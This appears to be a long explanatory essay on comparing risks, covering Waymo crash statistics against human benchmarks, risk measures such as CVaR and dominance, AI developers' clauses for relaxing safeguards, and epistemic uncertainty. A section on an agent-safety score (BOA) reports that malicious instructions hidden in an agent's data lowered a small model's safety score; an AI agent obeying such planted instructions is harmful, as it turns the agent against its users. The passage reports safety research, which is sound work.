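By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas, and it covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Three adjustments make the Waymo and human data more comparable.

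The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's records give the second kind of rate, because they count each time one of its own vehicles crashes. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing the fleet's rate with the number of crashes per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

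Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for unreported crashes. It must report every injury crash to the federal regulator, but an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are not reported to the police, so it sets the benchmark for injury crashes above the police figure. It does not adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments because it lacks a good estimate of how many go unreported. If anything, this favours human drivers in the comparison.

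Finally, Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its vehicles drive within each area, much like the correction in the motorway example. Location makes a big difference. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the local benchmark but would be only 66% below Phoenix's.

These are the results for all five areas together:

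| Type of crash | Humans, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

The improvement is uneven across types of crash. This table gives the number of injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, and the number that Waymo had, whoever was at fault:

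| Type of injury crash | Humans (expected) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single-vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear crashes fell by about half, and the others fell by more than 80%. As a result, front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, against about a sixth for humans. These shares alone do not show that Waymo has fewer front-to-rear crashes per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes for driverless vehicles and humans. This method needs no mileage data, so it can include companies that do not publish theirs, but it cannot show whether any type of crash has become more or less frequent.

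Chance has little effect on the figures for more common crashes, but it matters more for serious ones. The published figures imply that Waymo had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even 85% would be a large reduction, provided that the human benchmark is right.

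Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to support a firm conclusion about deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or roughly one death per 80 million miles. At that rate, one would expect only three or four deaths in Waymo's entire mileage, so Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data others would need to check it, and an earlier version of the analysis appeared in a journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). An independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, is described in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. From several companies' crash reports, the researchers kept only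 those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police, which were 22% of 736. Waymo was the only company that supplied its mileage, and its driverless cars had 64 of these crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans.

The institute's results varied a lot by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. These figures include crashes without injuries, so they can't be compared directly with Waymo's own. For injury crashes alone, the institute found an overall reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%. Since the two teams chose and cleaned their data differently, this agreement is fairly strong evidence that the reduction is real.

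Careful drivers seem unlikely to have fewer injury crashes per mile than Waymo overall, because their rate would have to be less than a fifth of the average. They could more plausibly do better on front-to-rear crashes, where they would need only about half the average rate. Insurance claims offer a partial check. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars. The more demanding baseline shrank the advantage only slightly, although people in recent cars are not necessarily careful.

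All these results describe past driving by one company on certain streets. They combine many versions of Waymo's software, and Koopman warns that any update or expansion to new places could make the record a poor guide to the future. They also provide little evidence about other companies' vehicles. Waymo uses a separate safety case before each release to decide whether its vehicles are safe enough, and does not claim that the comparison shows this.

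### Who gets hurt, and how

Koopman's main objection would hold even if the statistics were perfect. He accepts that a driverless fleet should cause no more total harm than comparable human-driven vehicles, but argues that this is not enough. He asks readers to imagine that every American car becomes autonomous and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Hardly anyone would call these cars acceptably safe, despite the lower total.

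At least three complaints are mixed together here. The victims are new, since far fewer schoolchildren die this way today. The driving is negligent, and a person who drove like that would lose their licence. The deaths also all follow one pattern, so the fix is obvious. Someone who judges safety by total deaths could answer that the third complaint is a reason to repair the cars, not to bring back human drivers who kill four times as many people. That answer has some force, because Koopman's argument is largely a prediction that the public would reject such cars, and the public could be wrong to do so.

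His second example is harder to answer. Suppose driverless taxis reduce the risk to their affluent passengers to zero but triple the risk to pedestrians. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, so total road deaths would fall from 40,000 to about 22,500. But pedestrians who could never afford the taxis would face three times the risk for someone else's benefit, and they could reasonably object even if they understood the numbers correctly.

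The published figures do not suggest that Waymo has shifted risk in this way, since injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%, more than the total. But crash counts miss some kinds of harm. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of 74 incidents in which robotaxis obstructed San Francisco's fire department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district is also one of the busiest for emergency services, which may explain much of the concentration, but its residents still bear the delays. The British safety charity RoSPA similarly worries that comparisons with human drivers in aggregate can hide important differences, because human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

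Instead of one total, Koopman proposes several requirements, all of which a fleet must meet. They include:

- no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles
- avoiding crashes as well as a competent professional driver would
- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users
- no behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence
- no increase in the risk of the transport system as a whole

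A good result on one requirement cannot make up for failing another. Most of these requirements are still comparisons, but with different baselines: an ordinary vehicle in the first, a professional driver in the second, and each group's present risk in the third.

The last requirement can fail even when the first is met. Suppose the risk per passenger-mile is 1 for a bus, 10 for a human-driven car and 4 for a robotaxi. If 70% of robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken the bus and 30% would have driven, their average risk rises from (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 10) = 3.7 to 4, even though the robotaxi is much safer than a human-driven car. Cheap rides may also lead people to travel more, but at Waymo's rate of injury crashes, a former driver could travel five times as far and still be in fewer of them.

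### The cost of waiting

The usual reply to Koopman is that delay also causes deaths. If a fleet would prevent deaths, human drivers will go on killing people while it is being made to meet further requirements. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which modelled different deployment dates for driverless vehicles. It found that deploying a system only slightly safer than humans could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

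To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that driverless cars could replace all human driving today and cut 40,000 annual deaths by 10%, or that everyone could wait ten years for cars that cut them by 50%. Deploying now would save 4,000 lives a year, and the better cars could still arrive on schedule, so waiting would result in 40,000 more deaths over the ten years.

The weak point in the argument about delay is the assumption that the better cars will arrive on schedule whether or not earlier ones are deployed. If early crashes cause a backlash that delays the better cars by three years, the country saves 4,000 lives a year during that time instead of 20,000. The loss is 48,000 lives over the three years, more than early deployment saved. Early deployment might instead speed up progress, because companies learn from real driving. The argument therefore depends on a forecast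 about engineering and politics that can't be derived from crash statistics.

Koopman, like the advocates of early deployment, does not want to wait for perfection. He says that once a fleet meets every requirement, there is no reason to hold it back for further improvement. The two sides disagree about a fleet that lowers total harm but fails some other requirement. Koopman would keep it off the road, and he acknowledges that this might mean saving somewhat fewer lives at first. This seems right when the failure imposes a new danger on people who get nothing in return, or when the company could fix it in a few months. It is less convincing when the failure is minor and would take years to fix.

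### Comparisons in advanced AI

People make similar arguments about advanced AI, where there is no record of past accidents from which to estimate the risk. Some researchers call an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) "safe" if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This threshold is absolute in form, but nobody would choose one so high without a terrible baseline in mind. These researchers expect that an AGI built with present techniques would almost certainly kill everyone, so 50% would be a great improvement, but the same system would be extraordinarily dangerous compared with not deploying an AGI at all.

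In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs the risk of building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) against the deaths that delaying it would allow. As a rough illustration, suppose that superintelligence would either prevent nearly all deaths or kill everyone. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

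This calculation counts only people who are alive now. If future generations count as well, extinction is far worse, and a much smaller reduction in its probability would justify the delay. The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would nearly abolish death. If the benefits are more modest, people lose less by waiting.

AI companies have used each other as a baseline. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy for severe risks, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI could do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic justified a similar clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 on the grounds that its own contribution to the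 risk would then be small.

If a dangerous capability is already freely available, one company's restraint may protect nobody. But each company can cite the others to justify releasing its own model. Suppose two companies each have a model that would create a 10% chance of catastrophe if released alone. The same criminals would misuse either one, so releasing both creates a risk of only 11%. Each company can then truthfully say that its model adds just 1 percentage point to the risk its rival has already created. Together, they have added 11 points compared with releasing neither model.

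OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would slow such a decline but not necessarily stop it. If a company relaxes its safeguards to just above the weakest competitor's, the next company has a lower standard to cite.

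## How can the risks of two actions be compared?

A baseline provides something to compare an action with, but not a way to decide which of the two has the lower risk. In the shuttle example this is easy, because the injuries are all equally severe and only their probability matters. When harms differ in severity, "lower risk" can mean several things, and these meanings can favour opposite actions. This is true even when the probabilities are known, so they are treated as known for now.

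### Four measures of risk

An operator has to choose between three actions. The first is certain to kill one person, the second has a 10% chance of killing 10 people, and the third has a 1% chance of killing 100. Write H for the harm, here the number of deaths. There are at least four ways to compare the actions:

- The *probability of any harm* is P(H > 0).
- *Expected harm*, as before, is the sum of probability × severity, which for the second action is 0.1 × 10 = 1.
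- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases.
- The *greatest possible harm* is the largest H that has any probability at all.

To calculate CVaR for the worst 5% of cases, sort the cases from worst to best, keep the worst 5%, and average them:

CVaR = (sum of probability × harm within the worst 5%) ÷ 0.05

Under the second action, people die in 10% of cases, so every case in the worst 5% has 10 deaths and the average is 10. Under the third, only 1% of cases have any deaths, so the worst 5% includes 4% in which nobody dies:

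((0.01 × 100) + (0.04 × 0)) ÷ 0.05 = 20

| Measure | One death for certain | 10% chance of 10 deaths | 1% chance of 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any death | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average deaths in the worst 5% of cases | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Greatest possible number of deaths | 1 | 10 | 100 |

All three actions have the same expected deaths. The third action is the safest and the first is the most dangerous when measured by the probability of any death. The order reverses when they are measured by average deaths in the worst 5% of outcomes. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because every figure in the table is correct.

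The 5% is also a choice. At 100%, CVaR covers every case and equals expected harm. As the percentage shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the greatest possible harm. The second and third actions tie at 10%, but at 1% the second scores 10 and the third scores 100.

Robot designers like CVaR because planning for the worst case and planning for the average both have faults. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) write in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage", but few passengers would be satisfied with a car that doesn't crash on average. In *Risk-Aware Robotics*, Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) give the example of a rescue robot in a collapsed building. It may find no acceptable route through the rubble if it plans for the worst case, but may take a route that ends the mission if it plans for the average.

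*RCSP* (2026), a method for steering robots among moving obstacles, shows how a planner can use the measure. The planner simulates many possible futures for each speed and direction the robot could choose. It then scores each choice as

average progress − λ × average risk in the riskiest futures

where λ sets how much progress the robot should give up for a better tail. The formula penalises moves that look fine on average but in a few futures take the robot into a closing gap.

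CVaR can also be read as expected harm with distorted probabilities. For the worst 5%, imagine an opponent who may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 20, as long as the total stays at 100%. The opponent would raise the 1% chance of 100 deaths to 20%, which gives 20 expected deaths, the same as in the table. (A worst case over rival estimates, rather than over outcomes, is a separate matter and comes later.)

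### Measures that can mislead

Some popular risk measures give indefensible answers. Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner pay a deposit to cover possible damage, and they ask what conditions a sensible deposit would meet. One condition is *monotonicity*, which means that if the damage from one robot would cost at least as much as the damage from another in every outcome, the first robot's deposit should be at least as large.

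A common risk measure, the average cost plus the variance (how spread out the costs are), breaks this condition. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller has a lower cost under one disturbance and the same cost under the other three. But its costs are more spread out, so it gets a higher risk score, 3.75 against 3.44.

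*Value at risk* has a different fault. At 5%, it is the smallest level of harm that an action has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. For the action with a 1% chance of 100 deaths, it is zero, because 1% is below the 5% cutoff. It can also be higher for a fleet than the sum of the values for each robot. Two independent robots that each have a 4% chance of killing someone both score zero, but the chance that at least one of them does so is 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the pair scores 1. In 2014 the committee that sets international banking standards replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

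Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case all satisfy Majumdar and Pavone's six conditions. The conditions rule out some bad measures, but they give no basis for choosing among these three, which rank the three actions differently.

### When the choice of measure doesn't matter

Sometimes one action is better on every reasonable measure. An action *stochastically dominates* another if it is never more likely to exceed any given level of harm, and is less likely to exceed at least one:

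P(H₁ > z) ≤ P(H₂ > z) for every level z

For example, a 1% chance of 100 deaths dominates a 2% chance of 100 deaths combined with a 3% chance of 5.

If one action dominates another, its expected harm is lower. The expected number of deaths equals the probability of at least one death, plus the probability of at least two, and so on. If none of these probabilities is higher for one action and at least one is lower, its expected number of deaths must be lower. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) includes the equivalent theorem for rewards, where more is better. The probability of any harm, CVaR and the greatest possible harm can't be lower for the dominated action either, though they may be equal for both. The same is true of any monotone measure that depends only on how likely each level of harm is. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*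 (2026) lists expected cost, the worst case, value at risk and CVaR as monotone.

Dominance leaves many pairs of actions unranked, including every pair in the table above. For example, the action that causes one certain death is the most likely to kill someone but can't kill more than one person, while the third action is unlikely to kill anyone but could kill 100. Dominance can never rank two actions with the same expected harm, because the dominant action must have lower expected harm.

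We can rank more pairs of actions by making a further assumption about spread. The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz proposed in 1970, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a distribution becomes riskier when probability moves from its middle to its ends without changing the average. By their criterion, the certain death is the least risky of the three actions and the 1% chance of 100 deaths is the riskiest. But someone who doesn't mind a wider spread of outcomes has no reason to accept this ranking.

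Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that dominance ranks more pairs of actions than it seems to. If the decision-maker cares about the total number of deaths in the world, that total is very uncertain for reasons unrelated to the choice. When this background uncertainty is wide enough, an action's effect on the probability of exceeding any given total depends almost entirely on its expected deaths. An action with lower expected harm can then dominate one that it would not dominate in isolation. The argument doesn't help a passenger who cares only about getting home uninjured.

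### "Probably less harmful" can run in a circle

It is tempting to skip the measures and ask which action will probably do less harm. Suppose three actions each have three equally likely levels of harm, independent of one another:

| Action | Possible harms | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

There are nine equally likely combinations of A and B. B does less harm in five of them: the three where B is 1, and the two where A is 9 and B is 6 or 8. So B is less harmful than A with probability 5/9. Counting the same way shows that C is less harmful than B, and A less harmful than C, each also with probability 5/9. A system that always switched to the action that would probably do less harm would therefore keep switching from A to B to C and back to A.

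Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, discuss an equivalent set of three-sided dice and report that with three independent options, the probabilities in such a circle can't all exceed about 0.618. With more options, this limit rises towards 3/4 but never exceeds it.

Those ceilings assume that the actions' harms are independent, which is often false when the same traffic affects every action. Suppose three traffic conditions are equally likely, and the harms in them are 1, 2, 3 for action A, 2, 3, 1 for action B and 3, 1, 2 for action C. Then A is less harmful than B with probability 2/3, B is less harmful than C with the same probability, and so is C than A. The comparisons again form a circle, even though all three actions have the same distribution of harm.

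A measure that gives each action one number can't rank actions in a circle, because numbers have an order. Choosing the action that is "probably less harmful" also ignores how much less harmful it is. The 1% chance of 100 deaths has a 99% probability of being less harmful than the certain death, but this comparison leaves out the 99 additional deaths in the remaining 1% of cases.

### Should catastrophes get extra weight?

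The simplest argument for comparing actions by expected harm is that doing so tends to reduce total harm over many choices. Suppose an operator prefers one certain injury to a 1% chance of 90 injuries, which has an expected harm of 0.9 injuries. Over 10,000 independent choices, this preference leads to 10,000 injuries instead of about 9,000. The argument suits a large fleet, which makes many choices. It is weaker for a single choice, or for a disaster that would leave no later choices to average over.

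A second argument starts from rules for consistent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the best-known version, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising expected *utility*, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. Under the most disputed axiom, *independence*, mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble should not reverse your preference between them.

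Many people reverse their preference between two options when the same chance of the same prize is removed from both. Most would take $1 million for certain over an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most would also take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Defenders of expected utility consider the reversal a mistake, while critics see it as a reasonable concern for avoiding the worst outcome.

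It seems reasonable to be extra cautious about large disasters, even if that means accepting more expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty do. Expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who counts all deaths equally and minimises the expected total must choose the second. Someone who wants to avoid the larger disaster might choose the first.

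One certain death, a 10% chance of 10 deaths and a 1% chance of 100 deaths all have an expected harm of 1 if every death counts equally. One way to treat the larger disasters as worse is to change the severity scale. If 100 deaths are 200 times as bad as one, perhaps because they would destroy a community, the 1% chance of 100 deaths has an expected harm of 2. Another way is to keep the scale and give bad outcomes extra weight. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory starts from the worst outcome and discounts the chance of doing better. If the discount is applied by squaring that chance, a 99% chance of avoiding 100 deaths counts as 98.01%, so the weighted harm is 100 × (1 − 0.9801) = 1.99. The 10% chance of 10 deaths then scores 1.9, and the certain death still scores 1.

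Extra weight on bad outcomes can make plans inconsistent over time. CVaR has this problem too, as Majumdar and Pavone show. For a simple illustration, let the limit be an average of 5 injuries in the worst half of cases. A robot will reach one of two places with equal probability. In one, 5 injuries are certain. In the other, there is a 25% chance of 10 injuries and otherwise none. The plan exactly meets the limit in either place. Judged before departure, however, the worst half of all cases averages

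((0.125 × 10) + (0.375 × 5)) ÷ 0.5 = 6.25

so the robot must reject a plan that it would accept wherever it ended up. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end, which restores consistency but makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

Changing the severity scale avoids this inconsistency, so it seems the better way to express special concern about disasters. Someone must then state openly how much worse 100 deaths are than one. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs until a robot behaves as desired can turn into "cost function hacking", but a scale that people agree on in advance is less open to that objection.

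Neither approach deals well with tiny probabilities of enormous harm. A 1 in 10³⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ deaths has an expected toll of 10 billion, more than the world's population, and giving catastrophes extra weight makes that toll count for even more. Dominance often lets people disregard such remote possibilities, which Tarsney considers an advantage.

### What one number leaves out

Two actions can have the same probability of causing a death, the same expected number of deaths and the same worst case, yet differ importantly in how they distribute the risk. Suppose one plan will certainly kill a particular person, and another will kill one of 100 people chosen by a fair lottery. Each plan will kill exactly one person, but the first puts all the risk on that person, while the second exposes each of the 100 people to a 1% risk.

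Minimising expected harm can concentrate risk on one person. A 90% risk of death for one person amounts to 0.9 expected deaths, while a 1% risk for each of 100 people amounts to 1, so a system that minimises expected deaths would choose the first. A designer can calculate each person's risk separately, as some trajectory planners do, but then needs a rule for trading one person's risk against another's.

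Consent also matters. A racing driver and a pedestrian may face the same probability of death, but only the driver agreed to it. If everyone's consent were required, though, any resident could veto all driving in town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more workable idea, that people may impose risks on each other as part of a fair system that benefits them all. This roughly covers the risks drivers impose on one another, but not risks imposed on someone who gets nothing in return.

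Risks are also hard to compare when the harms are of different kinds. Suppose one action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking someone's leg and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. The first has lower expected harm only if a death is more than ten times as bad as a broken leg. Most people would agree that it is, but comparing injuries with damage to a river or a loss of privacy is harder. Majumdar and Pavone express every cost in money, which at least makes the trade-offs explicit. The alternative is to rank harms in strict order, for example by considering property only when the risks to people are equal. Taken literally, that rule would justify destroying a warehouse to avoid a one in a trillion chance of a bruise.

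### A safety score for AI agents

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single number for measuring the safety of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and to operate tools such as email or a database. An agent can act differently each time it gets the same request, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Testers often run each request only once or a few times, so they can miss rare but dangerous behaviour.

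The proposed method, BOA, instead searches through the sequences of actions that the agent could take. A judge, itself a language model, labels each one safe or unsafe. The score is

(total probability of the safe sequences) ÷ (total probability of all sequences considered)

Suppose two safe sequences have probabilities of 60% and 25%, and an unsafe one has 10%. The remaining 5% belongs to sequences too unlikely to consider. The score is 0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.89.

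The researchers tested four older open models on 72 requests, some of which they chose because models had failed on them. The two best models had average scores of 0.53 and 0.52. On requests that all four models had handled safely in a single run, one of these two averaged only 0.88, so the single runs had missed some unsafe behaviour. When malicious instructions were hidden in the smallest model's data, general safety instructions lowered its score from 0.40 to 0.33, while instructions aimed at that attack raised it to 0.83.

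The score is one minus the probability of any harm across the sequences considered, so it ignores severity. An agent with a 1% chance of wiping a company's database scores 0.99, and one with a 10% chance of revealing a colleague's birthday scores 0.90. If the first harm is 1,000 times as bad as the second, the higher-scoring agent's expected harm is 100 times the other's.

The cut-off for unlikely sequences makes the search feasible, but a catastrophic sequence less likely than the cut-off has no effect on the score. In the example above, the true probability of safe behaviour could be anywhere from 85% to 90%, depending on how much of the missing 5% is safe.

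Lin and colleagues also treat the response to each tool command as fixed, although real websites and people vary, and they assume that the judge's labels are correct. Commands too badly written to run count as safe, which is reasonable for a measure of harm but lets an agent score well through incompetence. The smallest model benefited most from this rule and still had the lowest score.

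## What does "safest" mean when the probabilities are uncertain?

When the probabilities are uncertain, "lowest risk" could mean the lowest actual risk, the lowest risk according to someone's beliefs, or the lowest risk according to the evidence.

### The unloaded gun

Suppose a robber points a pistol at a shopkeeper and seems about to fire. Everyone in the shop has good reason to think the gun is loaded, but it is empty. Whether the shopkeeper is safe depends on the kind of safety in question:

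- *Objective* safety depends on the facts. The gun can't fire, so she is safe.
- *Subjective* safety depends on what somebody believes. She believes the gun is loaded, so by her own lights she is in danger. A customer whose horoscope promised a lucky day may believe she is safe.
- *Evidence-based* safety depends on what the available evidence supports. It suggests a loaded gun, so she is in danger, whatever the customer thinks.

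People ultimately care about the facts, since those determine whether anyone gets shot. But the shopkeeper can't act on a fact she has no way of knowing, and if safety depended only on how things turned out, a drunk driver who got home unhurt would have driven safely. Risk researchers usually avoid this result by treating objective risk as a frequency, meaning how often harm occurs in cases of the same kind. Somebody then has to choose the kind, and the risk depends on that choice. For example, guns pointed in robberies quite often kill people, but the frequency is zero if only empty guns are counted.

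The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another account, on which risk depends on how easily the harm could have happened. If the robber forgot to load the gun, a shooting could easily have happened. This matches how people talk about narrow escapes, but the encyclopedia notes that it is far from clear how to measure "easily".

Subjective safety has the opposite fault, because an action can count as safe merely because the system is unaware of the danger. The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian had lost track of them, so pulling over was safe according to its own model. But it had just hit somebody, which was strong evidence that somebody was close by, so the manoeuvre was unsafe by an evidence-based standard.

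The evidence-based sense seems right for a machine that has to choose before the outcome is known. Möller (2005) similarly argues in *Analysing Safety* that every evaluation of risk is an estimate, so a strictly objective concept of safety is impossible, and the best substitute is one that different people can check and agree on. This leaves open whose evidence counts. If a manufacturer knows about a brake defect but hasn't added this information to the vehicle's software, a fast approach to a junction may be safe on the evidence available to the vehicle but unsafe on the company's, and the company is then at fault.

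Ordinary moral judgement also seems to follow the evidence more than the facts. In *The Folk Ethics of Self-Defense*, Olsen, García Olier and Willemsen (2025) asked people how permissible it is to kill an attacker in self-defence when the threat to the defender's life is real or only apparent. On a scale from 1 (clearly impermissible) to 9 (clearly permissible), 202 people who read a bare description gave averages of 7.73 for the real threat and 7.28 for the apparent one. Among 331 people who read more detailed stories, the averages were 7.64 and 7.43, a difference that could be due to chance. When 350 people each saw both versions, the gap grew to 8.07 against 7.46, so the facts had some effect. Because these judgements concern permission to kill rather than safety, they support the evidence-based sense only indirectly.

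### Does uncertainty itself make an action less safe?

Two actions can have the same estimated risk even when there is much more evidence for one estimate than for the other. Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that safety is therefore more than the opposite of risk, because it depends on epistemic uncertainty as well as on the severity and probability of harm. On their view, if two actions match in severity and probability, the one that people understand better is safer.

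Suppose a traveller can cross a river by either of two old wooden bridges. Villagers say that bridges like the first have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing. A team of engineers has inspected the second and estimates its chance of collapsing at 1 in 5,000. Many people would prefer the second bridge, although its stated risk is higher.

That preference doesn't yet prove that uncertainty matters separately from probability. The traveller may simply doubt the villagers. If there is a 1% chance that they are badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 10, the probability of a collapse is

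(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. The first bridge is then the riskier one in the ordinary sense. A fair test of the three-part view needs a case in which the probability already includes all such doubts.

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, replied that the three-part view relies on too narrow a meaning of "risk". If risk includes uncertainty about the consequences, then safety is the opposite of risk, and "safe" means that the risk is acceptable. The Society for Risk Analysis also treats safety and risk as opposites in its 2018 glossary, which Transportstyrelsen quotes.

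Much of this dispute is about words. Both sides accept that two actions with equal probability and severity of harm can differ in safety, but they disagree about whether to call this a difference in risk. For someone who has to choose between actions, it is more useful to ask how much extra probability of harm is worth accepting to remove a given amount of uncertainty. Neither side can answer that, because neither provides an agreed unit of uncertainty.

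Hansson's practical case for the three-part view comes from engineering. The Titanic had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save. The same money would save far more lives elsewhere, so the lifeboats fail a cost-benefit analysis. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong, and an error could lead to disaster.

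Engineers already work this way. For example, they give a bridge a *safety factor* of 2 so that it can carry twice the greatest load they expect. Standard accounts list five things that safety factors guard against. Two of them, unexpectedly heavy loads and unexpectedly weak materials, can often be described with probabilities. The other three are mistakes in the theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error, and their probabilities are much harder to estimate. Sweden similarly plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. Hansson observes that not all of these barriers are necessary by the usual standards of risk calculation, but the clay is there in case the copper fails for a reason nobody thought of.

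This is a good argument for some protection against unknown errors, but it doesn't show how much is enough. A second set of lifeboats would protect against unknown errors in the first, but nobody installs one. An engineer who stops at one set has made at least a rough judgement about how likely the calculations are to be wrong, even if Hansson is right that no calculation can accurately correct for its own mistakes.

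*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies the same idea to software that learns from examples, normally by minimising its average error on them. This deals with risk but not with ignorance. The examples may come from conditions unlike those in which people will use the software. They may also include so few cases of a rare kind that the software's output on such cases depends on the designer's assumptions instead of data. The average error is also a poor guide if a hospital will use the software on only a handful of patients.

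Varshney concludes that minimising average error is good enough for choosing the top news story on a web page, where mistakes are harmless and there are billions of clicks to learn from, but not for medical diagnosis or prison sentencing. For those he recommends, among other things, models that people can read and that leave out factors with no causal connection to the outcome. Such models may score worse on the usual tests, but he thinks the loss is justified because people can spot and remove quirks of the training data that would cause harm elsewhere.

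### One use and a hundred uses

We can test whether uncertainty matters apart from probability by comparing two options whose risk estimates already account for every doubt. Long experience has shown that Option K (for "known") has a 1% risk of injuring someone each time it is used. Option U (for "uncertain") is new. There is a 50% chance that it has a defect that makes its risk 2% on every use, and without the defect its risk is zero.

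For a single use, the probability of injury with option U is

(0.5 × 0%) + (0.5 × 2%) = 1%

which is the same as for K. Someone who cares only about whether an injury occurs has no reason to prefer either.

Now suppose an operator uses the same option 100 times. Both options average one injury, but the probabilities of particular totals differ:

| Injuries in 100 uses | Option K | Option U |
|---|---|---|
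| At least 1 | 63% | 43% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 30% |
| At least 3 | 8% | 16% |
| At least 4 | 1.8% | 7.1% |

With U, the injuries cluster because they share a cause, as with the misaligned camera. The defect is present on either all 100 occasions or none.

Epistemic uncertainty therefore matters for repeated choices, but not always for the worse. An operator who wants the best chance of no injuries at all should choose U, while one who fears a cluster of injuries, perhaps because the local hospital can treat only three people, should choose K. The analyst can capture this difference with ordinary measures of risk by applying them to all 100 uses together rather than to each use separately, so uncertainty need not count as a third ingredient of safety.

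Uncertainty can also be useful, because the operator can learn. If the operator starts with U and switches to K after the first injury, the expected number of injuries over 100 uses falls from 1 to about 0.72, since an injury proves that U is defective. The operator can't reduce K's expected injuries this way, because its risk is already known. The advantage depends on the uses happening one after another. If 100 shuttles receive the same software update on the same morning, the operator may find out about the defect only after several people are hurt.

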